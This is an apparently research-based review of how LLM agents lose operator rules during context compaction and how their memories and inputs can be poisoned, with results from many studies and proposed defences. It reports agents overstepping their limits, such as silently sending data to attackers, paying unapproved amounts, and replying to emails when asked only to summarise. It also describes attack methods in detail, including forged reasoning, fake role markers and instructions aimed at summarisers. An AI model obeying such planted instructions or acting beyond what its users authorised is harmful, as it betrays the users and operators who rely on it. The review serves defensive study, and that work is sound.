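The small samples matter more for individual models than for the overall result. GLM had no violations in 27 episodes, but its true rate could still be around 10%, so the table doesn't show that it is safe. A larger run on five of the models, with 54 episodes per cell, found an average increase of 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

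Chen found the same failure when testing compaction components from popular agent frameworks. The tests ran 20 episodes each, mostly with DeepSeek, one of the two worst performers in the main test.

| Component | Method | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, with a summarising step | Summary | 65% (DeepSeek) |
| LangMem's summarising component | Summary | 95% (DeepSeek), 70% (GLM) |
| AutoGen's message buffer | Drops the oldest turns | 100% (DeepSeek) |

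GLM's 70% is striking because its own summaries had preserved every rule in the main test. Resistance evidently depends on the harness as well as the model.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this independently in *Ghost in the Context*. He took records of real agent runs on AutoGen and OpenHands, a coding agent, and replayed them with a rule added either to a protected place, such as the system prompt, or to an early message. He then varied the ratio of the amount of history to the space available for it. The protected rules survived at every ratio. In OpenHands, rules in early messages survived until the history filled the available space, and then none did. One AutoGen method keeps the beginning and end of the history. It preserved the early-message rule in 43% of cases when the history needed half the available space, and in none when it needed three times the available space. In Chen's sessions,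 keeping the oldest turn prevented every violation, but the rule was in that turn.

The replays show what these systems do when they run out of context, but they don't measure how often that happens. None of the original histories came close to filling the available context; the fullest used about 11% of it.

Santos-Grueiro's results on behaviour are also much less alarming than Chen's. Truncation removed or damaged the rule in 20 of 90 runs with five models, but no agent proposed a forbidden action in any run. However, the tool descriptions still hinted at the rules in every run. In a separate comparison, agents without the rule disclosed a protected document in 4 of 24 runs, and agents with the rule never did. Chen's requests lead directly to the forbidden action, and the agent has little else to indicate that the action is forbidden. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a safe action was available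 and clues favoured it. How often a lost rule causes harm probably depends on those clues, which the invoice agent would lack if its payment tool accepts any amount.

### Causing the omission on purpose

An attacker can exploit compaction by getting a rule dropped from the summary. Unlike most prompt injections, this attack can work without any planted instruction in the agent's context when the agent acts. Chen tested two forms, and in both the attacker only needs to control content that the agent reads. One adds bulk text, which triggers compaction sooner or leaves less room for the rule in the summary. The other plants an instruction aimed at the summarising step.

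Across all seven models combined, neither form of attack caused more violations than compaction alone, which produced them in 30% of episodes. The attacks did affect some models. GLM never broke a rule after ordinary compaction, but did so in 22% of episodes with the planted instruction. Gemini resisted that instruction completely, but broke the rule in 19% of episodes with bulk text. Claude resisted both attacks, though it had failed in 19% of episodes without any attack.

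Resisting one fixed instruction is weak evidence of safety. Chen tried six strategies on three models using the organisational rules, and kept the best one for each model.

| Version of the attack | DeepSeek | GLM | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk document, no instruction | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| Original planted instruction | 95% | 55% | 0% |
| Best strategy for that model | 100% | 85% | 65% |

Chen emphasises Claude's rise from 0% to 65%, but a bulk document with no instruction already reached 40%. The original instruction seems to have made Claude's summaries more careful about the rule, and better wording seems to have avoided that effect. Choosing the best of six after the fact also inflates the top figures slightly. Instructions tuned on the other two models worked on Claude only 10–20% of the time.

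A dishonest supplier could send a long invoice with text aimed at the summariser, but he can't see whether the harness has summarised the history or what the summary contains.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to keep the rules separate from the summary. In what Chen calls constraint pinning, the harness copies each rule into a protected store, restores it word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains it. This reduced violations to 0% on all seven models, both without an attack and with the two fixed attacks. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Stronger instructions to omit the rule shouldn't help an attacker much, because the pinned copy never passes through the summary.

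Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious either. On permitted versions of the tasks, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the limit, agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of requests, against 90% for agents with the rule in their full history. A prompt that marked outside content as untrusted left violations at 43% after ordinary compaction, about the same as no defence, because it couldn't restore a missing rule.

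The harness first has to find the rules. Wang and colleagues automated this with a small model that reads each user message and adds any standing instruction to a list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The list captured 90–95% of rules in their three scenarios, leaving the rest unprotected, and agents then chose the permitted option in 93–96% of test questions. Chen notes that pinning can't protect a rule that nobody stated in quotable form.

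Pinned rules can also outgrow the space set aside for them. Santos-Grueiro simulated this in 48 cases, and in 25 of them the harness kept running with some of its active rules missing. He recommends checking beforehand that the whole set fits and stopping if it doesn't. With that check, the harness stopped in all 25 cases. For the invoice agent, stopping would be inconvenient but much better than continuing without the limit.

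### Who is allowed to change a rule?

A pinned rule stays in the context, but an attacker can still try to persuade the model that it no longer applies. A cancellation notice in an old tool result, which the harness then summarised, worked in 2% of Chen's trials. A message in the recent history that impersonated the operator worked in 17%. When the rule was labelled as one that nothing in the conversation could override, the impersonation worked in 10%. With 60 trials in each group, the difference is about four trials, too few to show that the label helped. Chen argues that the problem will remain as long as operators assert their authority in the same text stream that attackers can write to.

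Compaction can make it easier to impersonate the user. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the harness inserted the summary as a user message. Text from a document can therefore reappear in the summary labelled as the user's. This undermines programs such as Progent, which derive a list of permitted actions from the user's request and block everything else.

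In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment, but the summary then lists it as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's new request and permits the payment. Frontier models usually marked such instructions as suspicious in their summaries, but they rarely marked false data. When a notice simply stated a different account for the rent, permissions based on the user's own words never allowed payment to that account, while permissions based on the summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions and 59% with another.

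Better summaries can't fully solve this, as Fei and colleagues prove. Let p_L be the chance that a checker accepts a detail from a genuine record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. For any checker that sees only text,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different genuine and forged texts are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If the forger copies the usual format perfectly, the distance is 0, and the checker must accept forgeries as often as genuine records.

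One proposed defence attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keeps the tagged messages unchanged when the history is summarised. The agent still reads the summary, but the program that grants permissions reads only the tagged messages, and permits nothing if any are missing, altered or out of order. In 40 attacked episodes, no attacker's action succeeded. An attacker can still block the agent's work by tampering with the record of messages. The tags also don't verify details that the user leaves to a document. If an employee asks the agent to pay whatever account an invoice gives, the payment is safe only if the invoice is genuine.

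## Does storing memories outside the context window create a new weakness?

Storing memories outside the context window creates a new weakness because an agent can save a hostile instruction and act on it in a much later session, when the original document is no longer in context. How often this happens depends mainly on whether the new request resembles the stored entry and on how much legitimate material the memory holds.

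Because the context window is finite and each new session normally starts empty, the harness writes useful information to a file or database and loads some of it later. The invoice agent might save each supplier's bank details, so that the employee doesn't have to repeat them every week. Untrusted text can affect all four stages of this process:

1. **Writing.** The model calls a memory tool, or a separate program reads the conversation and decides what to keep. The conversation includes any emails and web pages the agent opened, so outside text usually enters here.
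2. **Storage.** The system may rewrite, merge or link entries, which can erase the record of where a fact came from.
3. **Retrieval.** Many systems turn the new request into an embedding and fetch the entries whose embeddings are most similar. An attacker can word an entry to resemble likely requests.
4. **Use.** The harness adds the retrieved entries to the prompt, where the model may take them for the user's own preferences.

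*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the stored entry need not copy the attacker's words, because the system may have summarised them. An attack has to get through every stage, so

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved).

If each stage works 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 51% of the time.

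### One web page, several days later

*When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates the full sequence on a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. In its scenario, an attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a page about national parks with hidden instructions. The assistant answers the user's question normally, because the instructions target the model that summarises the session at the end. Forged conversation markers make that model treat the instructions as part of its own directions and copy them into the stored summary.

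Bedrock places stored summaries among the system instructions of later sessions, and developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant booked it and also sent the details to the attacker's server without telling the user.

This was a single demonstration with Amazon's protective filter, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. Amazon responded that the filter's prompt-attack setting provides effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this attack, but doesn't report how often the attack succeeds with or without them.

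### Early attacks and their assumptions

Earlier attackers had much more access. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's database and that the victim's request would contain a trigger phrase. They used a program to search for a trigger that gives any request containing it an embedding far from those of ordinary requests. Only requests containing the trigger then retrieve the hostile records.

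The paper tested the attack on driving, question-answering and medical-record agents. On average, 81% of requests with the trigger retrieved only poisoned records, and 63% ended in the harm the attacker wanted. The 63% figure is less reliable because the paper doesn't report how often harm occurred without the attack. In one version of the medical agent, the model chose the attacker's action in only 8% of cases where poisoned records were retrieved, yet 69% of all test cases counted as harmful.

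The attack poisoned only 20 of about 23,000 driving records and 4 of 10,000 question-answering passages. The paper reports a poisoned share below 0.1% throughout, but 2 of about 700 medical records is closer to 0.3%.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that doesn't require write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user whose conversations are stored in the same memory as everyone else's. For example, the attacker asks about one patient while claiming that the patient's data has moved to another patient's record, and the agent saves its mistaken reasoning as an example to follow. Across three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2% of the injections succeeded, and the agents produced the attacker's reasoning in response to 76.8% of later questions about the victim.

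Of these agents, the medical one started with four records in memory and the others with none. The attacker sent 10 or 15 different hostile queries, compared with 30 or 50 ordinary ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the medical attack after adding six legitimate records, two of them about the victim.

| Model | Empty memory, 3 records retrieved | Six legitimate records, 3 retrieved | Six, 5 retrieved | Six, 10 retrieved |
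|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 6% | 20% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Legitimate records about the victim took places in the prompt that poisoned records could have filled. Retrieving more records brought the poisoned ones back into the prompt. However, the test used one pair of patients and one question, and it compared records by the number of differing characters, not by meaning.

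Dong and colleagues had found a less consistent effect. Raising the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success from 69% to 31% on one medical dataset, but only from 96% to 89% on another and from 99% to 98% on a shopping agent. They suggest that the first dataset's questions were so short and alike that ordinary records could easily displace the hostile ones. Ordinary records therefore protect an agent only when they resemble the victim's request at least as closely as the hostile records do.

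### Poisoning an assistant through a document

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who could send a document, as a dishonest supplier might, but couldn't write to the firm's database or log in as a user. The documents were designed to make an assistant save a false memory about its user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a certain address. The researchers then placed false memories among harmless ones and tested them in new conversations. The table shows results for memories meant to change an agent's actions. Each rate covers only cases that passed the previous stage, and the last two columns are for requests on a related topic.

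| Model | Memory written | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 94% | 60% |

Claude's advantage came almost entirely from refusing to save the memory. Once the memory was stored, Claude still acted on it in most related tasks.

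The attack depended on a related request. When the new request was about something else, the system retrieved the false memory only 13–18% of the time, and agents acted on it in 6–17% of those cases. In a separate calculation that combined all the stages, the attack changed an agent's actions in 3–66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. A supplier who plants a false memory can still expect a related request, because he knows the firm will eventually pay his invoices.

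Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on commercial websites. It planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The attack therefore works on real products, but these rates don't measure how often it works in general, because the researchers chose examples that had already succeeded in their main tests.

### Does the design of the memory matter?

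Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five memory systems by giving agents a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. A single tool result in the first task contained a hostile instruction, such as one to send $10 to a certain account. The researchers counted in how many later tasks the agent retrieved the instruction and in how many it met the attacker's goal. The table's first two result columns cover tasks of one kind, with an instruction tuned to each memory system. The last two cover mixed tasks, after about 48 earlier conversations had filled the memory. All the results are from agents using GPT-5.6 Luna.

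| System | What it stores | Retrieved | Goal met | Retrieved, full memory | Goal met, full memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 93% | 44% | 38% | 5% |
| Memora | Facts linked to whole sessions | 93% | 30% | 44% | 5% |
| Letta | A core always in view, plus archives | 72% | 46% | 8% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 72% | 21% | 19% | 3% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts | 31% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

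Graphiti stored the poisoned content in every run but seldom retrieved it. Its searches return short facts about how things are related, and in one case that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts omitted the malicious instruction. A firm can therefore have poisoned content in its database for a long time without any effect.

The full memory accounts for much of the drop in the last two columns, though mixing the tasks also contributed. Letta retrieved the poison in 56% of mixed tasks without the earlier conversations in memory and in 8% with them. Even with a full memory, agents using Memora met the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of runs, but in only 5% of later tasks.

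With the tuned instructions, all five systems met the attacker's goal more often in later tasks than in the task where the instruction arrived. For A-MEM, the rate was 44% in later tasks and 19% in the original one. A developer who checked the agent's behavior only while it read the document would miss most of the danger.

The poison also spread. When an agent obeyed the instruction, the system could save a record of that, which then looked like an established habit. In between 37% and 63% of the tasks where agents retrieved tuned poison, they retrieved at least one of these later entries.

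### Reviewing memories before saving them

Checking each entry before storing it is an imperfect defence, because a checker can only look for signs of an attack and so can miss attacks or flag harmless entries. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's queries. With a prompt describing the exact trick, it caught 131 of 135 on one medical dataset but none of 135 on the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 123 of 135 on the same medical dataset but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries.

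Scoring each entry for trustworthiness did no better. When Sunil and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for the scoring, it rejected all 23 entries, which left the agent with no stored memories. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 entries with a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned.

False statements stored in memory are harder to catch than injected instructions. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added false sentences to an agent's memory, such as a wrong count of the user's playlists. The sentences contained no instructions and made up only 1.2% of the memory, but they cut the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in another test stopped none of the 360 false memories. The attacker knew the questions in advance, however. A supplier who writes that his bank account has changed can probably also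 predict what the agent will be asked, and a filter can't determine whether he is lying.

In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, some models saved fewer false memories when instructed not to save memories from documents. The best such prompt cut the rate of false memories about preferences and behaviour from 95% to 6% on Kimi-K2.6, but an attack adapted to the prompt raised it to 65%.

### Separate stores for each user

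Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA's usual route, because the attacker's conversations never reach the victim's store. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over the victim's account. But that is a much harder attack, and anyone who managed it could do more harm than planting a memory would. None of these studies measures the benefit of separation directly.

Keeping each user's memory separate doesn't prevent an attack when the victim brings in the hostile text. Unit 42's travel assistant kept an isolated memory for each user, but the attack still worked because the user supplied the link to that text. The isolation only confined the damage to that user.

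### Recording where a memory came from

A system can instead label each memory with its source and trust outside sources less. *Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that adding source trust to the score that ranks memories cut poisoning between agents from about 63% to 3% on two small models, although an attacker who forged the source regained some success.

Karunanidhi shows why the strength of such a penalty is hard to set. Suppose the system ranks memories by

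score = a × similarity + b × trust.

An untrusted entry then outranks a trusted one when its lead in similarity is more than b/a times the gap in trust. With the default settings of Karunanidhi's own system, the lead needed was 0.175. Wording the false memories like the question raised their similarity by 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. A stronger penalty raised the lead needed to about 0.54, which brought accuracy back up from 32% to 70% when most outside material was harmless and the answers came from trusted sources. But when the answers came from outside, accuracy fell to 4%, because the penalty excluded every useful memory.

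Labels also have to stay with information as it passes through other tools. In a synthetic test, *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that poisoned information passed through a trusted tool took on that tool's high rating, and the attack succeeded every time. Tracing the information back to its original source reduced the success rate to zero, but limiting trust in outside sources also blocked true corrections from them.

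*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. Six models each worked through a simulated office job with 150 planted memories. In one condition, the model could see which memories were untrusted. In another, the harness also blocked untrusted memories from starting a payment or sending data without the user's confirmation. The table shows how many planted memories caused a wrong action, and how many requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user when there was no attack.

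| Model | Wrong action, no defence | Labels shown | Rules enforced | Completed alone, no defence | Completed alone, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
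| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 86% |

Labels alone were enough for four models but not for Llama or Terra. Enforcement worked on all six, except when the simulated user, who approved one bad request in ten, approved Llama's mistakes. Enforcement required one question or confirmation for each outside fact the agent relied on. After that, the system stored the fact as the user's own statement.

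Showing labels without enforcing them could be more disruptive. Gemini completed only 70% of requests on its own because the system merged the user's answers with untrusted entries and marked the result untrusted, which led the agent to ask again.

The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. A real employee might confirm a supplier's new account number by checking it against the forged email it came from.

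Labels also make it possible to clean up after an attack. When Motwani withdrew the hostile documents at the end of each run, the labelled systems deleted every memory that came from them. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted memories that the agents had saved remained, because nothing connected them to their source. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories the clean-up also deleted.

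## Why do agents obey instructions hidden in the content they read?

Agents obey hidden instructions because the model has to infer which parts of its input have authority. The software running the agent sends, for example, an employee's request and a supplier's invoice to the model as one sequence of tokens. The model uses cues such as role markers, position and writing style to judge who wrote each part, and an attacker can imitate many of them.

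### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Willison named prompt injection in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. Dziemian and colleagues credit the distinction between direct and indirect injection to Perez and Ribeiro and to Greshake and colleagues. Perez and Ribeiro wrote about direct injection in 2022. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could inject instructions indirectly, by planting them in content that an application retrieves.

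Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and sends what the user typed, such as a name, separately. Because SQL has a strict grammar, the database can parse the command before it processes the name, so nothing in the name can change the command.

A language model has no grammar that separates instructions from data. The British cybersecurity official David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next token, so developers can train it to treat some text as data but can't guarantee that it will. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer.

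The comparison with databases also fails because an agent has to act on parts of an invoice, while a database never needs to treat a customer's name as guidance on what to do.

### How a model decides who is speaking

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the cues that models use internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answers and tool output. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to identify the role. Because only the markers differed between roles, the probe could learn only their effect.

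Next, the researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% without markers, and 85% when markers labelled the whole conversation as user text. The model represented text that sounded like reasoning in almost the same way as text labelled as reasoning. The researchers found a similar pattern in 200 conversations on each of four open-weight models. When they labelled users' messages as tool output, the probe still gave those messages a 76–88% probability of being user text.

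Models act on their own reasoning, so forged reasoning can make them comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. When Ye and colleagues added it to harmful chat requests, six OpenAI models complied about 60% of the time, compared with almost never without it. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked nearly as well as plausible ones. But when another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the imitated style, success fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that most of the effect came from the style.

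The researchers also tested agents that had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. A fake user command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%. In another 1,000 attempts, they varied only the text around the command, for example by stating that the user had written it. The success rate rose from 2% when the probe rated the command least like user text to 70% when it rated the command most like user text.

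A model that mistakes the source of a command doesn't always obey it. Most of the models refused the plain fake command, even though the probe generally classifies user-style text in a tool result as user text. Ye and colleagues think these models have learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to track where text came from. That would explain why a new style of attack can succeed where an old one fails. But they probed only open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

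### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers try to strengthen the role markers by training models on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that sets which instruction to follow when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in 2024. Willison notes in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that they chose a ranking because some instructions in untrusted text are harmless, and refusing them all could make a model less useful. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, the first version used GPT-3.5 Turbo and had three levels.

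The current version has four: system, developer, user and tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a process of elimination. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th source would accept, starting with the most trusted. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

In the invoice case, the system prompt forbids payments to unapproved suppliers, and the employee then forbids large payments without her consent. The agent can't obey both and also follow an instruction in an invoice to pay €7,400 immediately, so it should ignore that instruction. But the definition discards an instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-priority one. If an invoice contains an instruction to send a copy of the payment record to an outside address, and nobody has forbidden that, the definition allows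 the agent to comply.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking. Each exercise had a trusted instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program could check whether GPT-5-Mini obeyed it. An attacking model wrote a less trusted message to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, then tested and revised the message. The training rewarded GPT-5-Mini for responses that still passed the check. Some exercises only appeared to call for a refusal, so that GPT-5-Mini couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

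After training, the model followed the instruction hierarchy in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the testers still succeeded about 12% of the time. Training makes the forbidden response less likely, but nothing in the model rules it out. The model did not improve at handling conflicts between system and developer messages, and its answers won slightly fewer comparisons in ordinary chat.

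*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) proposes bringing this training closer to the SQL solution by teaching models to treat a trusted instruction as a function and less trusted text as the data it works on. Because this separation is learned, it can still fail.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, show how weakly open-weight models can rank instructions by their source. They gave 14 models conflicting but harmless instructions, such as different styles for naming a field, and scored 1.89 million replies. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-14B followed the user over a tool result only 53% of the time. When the operator's instruction came first, in the system message, the same model followed it in 6% of conflicts with a later message. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained on an instruction hierarchy, mostly followed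 the operator's instruction when they acted.

Putting an instruction in the system role didn't give it more authority, even on gpt-oss. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a file, all the models followed an operator's instruction less often when it was in the real system message (the developer message on gpt-oss) than when the same labelled text came first in a user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. At most 2.9% of replies mentioned the conflict between instructions or hedged about it, so a user would seldom learn that the agent had chosen the other instruction.

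The experiment shows that models don't apply a fixed ranking of roles, and that the order and placement of instructions can determine which one they follow. It is weak evidence of how often an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in an invoice, because the instructions tested were not attacks, and the tool result came from a tool for reading configuration settings, whose output a model might reasonably obey.

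### Which cues pass for authority?

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition that shows which cues attackers tried and how often each kind of attempt worked. A language model tagged the attempts, and the researchers reduced the tags to 27 categories, 14 of which are listed in the table.

| What the attacker's text does | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Imitates the model's own reasoning | 4.3% |
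| Tells the agent to stop thinking critically or about safety | 4.1% |
| Promises rewards or threatens punishment | 4.0% |
| Imitates the formatting that separates messages | 4.0% |
| Presents the task as a simulation, game or story | 3.7% |
| Invents messages from the user and assistant | 3.7% |
| Forges the output of a tool or service | 3.7% |
| Imitates a system prompt | 3.6% |
| Claims a valid reason for the action | 3.5% |
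| Claims that other people have approved it | 3.5% |
| Impersonates the user or someone in authority | 3.4% |
| Claims urgency | 3.3% |
| Switches language | 1.9% |
| Appeals to emotion | 1.6% |

Imitated reasoning was the most successful category overall, even though the competition had turned reasoning off for most of the models. This result fits Ye and colleagues' experiments. Imitated reasoning was also among the three most successful categories against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models. Imitated formatting also ranked highly against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

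But 24 of the 27 categories had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, so the ranking isn't very informative. Attempts had about four tags on average, so one successful attack could raise the rates of several categories. Contestants also chose their own targets, and a category could rank higher because skilled contestants used it or because it was used against weaker models. Many different cues seem to be able to help an attack succeed, but we can't tell from these figures how much any one cue contributed.

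### Following an injection through an agent

A final success rate also doesn't show where an attack failed. The model may have dropped the instruction when it summarised the document, or kept it and refused to act on it later. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tracked each injection by putting a unique random code in it. The study covered 950 runs with five models, including 256 control runs without an attack. The agents had to summarise a document and email the summary to a supervisor, and the injection told them to send a report to the attacker as well.

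Wang recorded four stages:

1. **Exposure:** the code appears in something the agent reads.
2. **Persistence:** the agent writes the code to memory.
3. **Relay:** a second agent reads it from memory.
4. **Execution:** the code appears in an outgoing report.

In the text tests, every model was exposed to the injection, so the differences between models arose after exposure. The relay test used two agents running on the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not save the code to memory in any of their 40 runs, and GPT-5-mini left it out in 17 of 20. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek Chat saved it every time. Whenever the code reached memory, it also reached the outgoing report.

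The next table shows how many runs without a defence reached execution, depending on how the injection arrived.

| Where the injection was | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the agent's memory | 12 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| In a web page, passed on through memory | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
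| In a tool result | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| In a request to gain more privileges first | 0 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 1 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

DeepSeek's results range from complete resistance to complete failure. Wang suggests that the model gives less weight to stored memories than to live tool results. But in the relay test, the second DeepSeek agent also received the injection from memory, and the injected instruction was carried out in all eight runs. The wording of the stored note may therefore matter more than whether it arrives through memory or a tool result.

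Wang also concludes that Claude filters injections when it writes to memory but not when it reads from it. The evidence is a small test with PDF files, in which Claude Haiku read notes written by GPT-4o mini. The code reached the outgoing report in two of three runs. This conflicts with the first row of the table, where Claude read poisoned memories 40 times and never passed on the code. The measure may also be too broad, because it would count an agent as compromised for merely copying the code into an honest report. Wang checked 22 successful text runs by hand for such errors but doesn't report checking the PDF runs.

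Wang used one kind of task and openly worded injections in all the runs, and set the models to vary their output as little as possible. The eight successes in eight runs may therefore be little more evidence than a single success.

Compromised agents often sent the supervisor's report correctly and then sent the attacker's, so an employee who checked only that her task was complete would not notice the attack. GPT-4o mini typically followed the injection in its next step, while DeepSeek sometimes finished the whole task first.

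### Is prevention impossible?

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writes that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One of his readers objected that the paper he linked to was about jailbreaks and did not prove that prevention is impossible. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI has also said the problem may never be fully solved, and that none of 129 browser test scenarios succeeded against Anthropic's model.

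Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof. A secure agent should make the same decision about a payment however an invoice words or encodes the same content. There are endless ways to do that, and training can cover only some of them, so good behaviour in training can't guarantee good behaviour on the next version. Nor can the model always tell trusted text from untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

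½ × (1 − TV),

where TV is again the total variation distance, here between the model's internal representations of the two kinds of text. A distance of 0.9, for example, would leave an error rate of at least 5%.

The proof shows that training alone can't certify a model as secure, which is a narrower claim than the word "impossible" suggests. A model could still handle every version correctly without anyone being able to prove it. Pant and colleagues also assume that the two kinds of text overlap inside the model, and they measured this overlap in only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The theorem doesn't apply if software outside the model authorises the actions, or if the architecture gives each token a source label that an attacker can't change.

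A harder problem remains even if a model separates instructions from data perfectly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, point out that a document can change what an agent ought to do without giving it an instruction. Suppose an email says that the manager has approved the €7,400 payment. The agent should pay only if this is true. As in Fei and colleagues' proof about forged records, an agent with the same evidence in both cases must treat them alike, so reducing how often it pays on forged approvals increases how often it holds up real ones by the same amount. An agent that pays 10% of the time will pay on 10% of the forged approvals and hold up 90% of the real ones.

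The argument assumes that the agent must decide without further evidence. If it can ask the employee or look up the approval in a trusted record, it can tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that whether such pairs of cases exist depends on what the agent can verify, but they expect these pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

In their main experiment, an attacking model rewrote emails to make an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply that the user hadn't authorised. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals, most often by inventing an earlier message from the user. However, the assistant's system prompt told it to act without checking with the user when it judged an action appropriate. An assistant that checked first would probably have done much better.

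Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't necessarily keep it within the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models only to summarise emails, some of which falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of those emails, while SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88%. The rates were almost as high for emails without the false claim, at 50% and 85%, so the models' main failure was going beyond what the user had asked.

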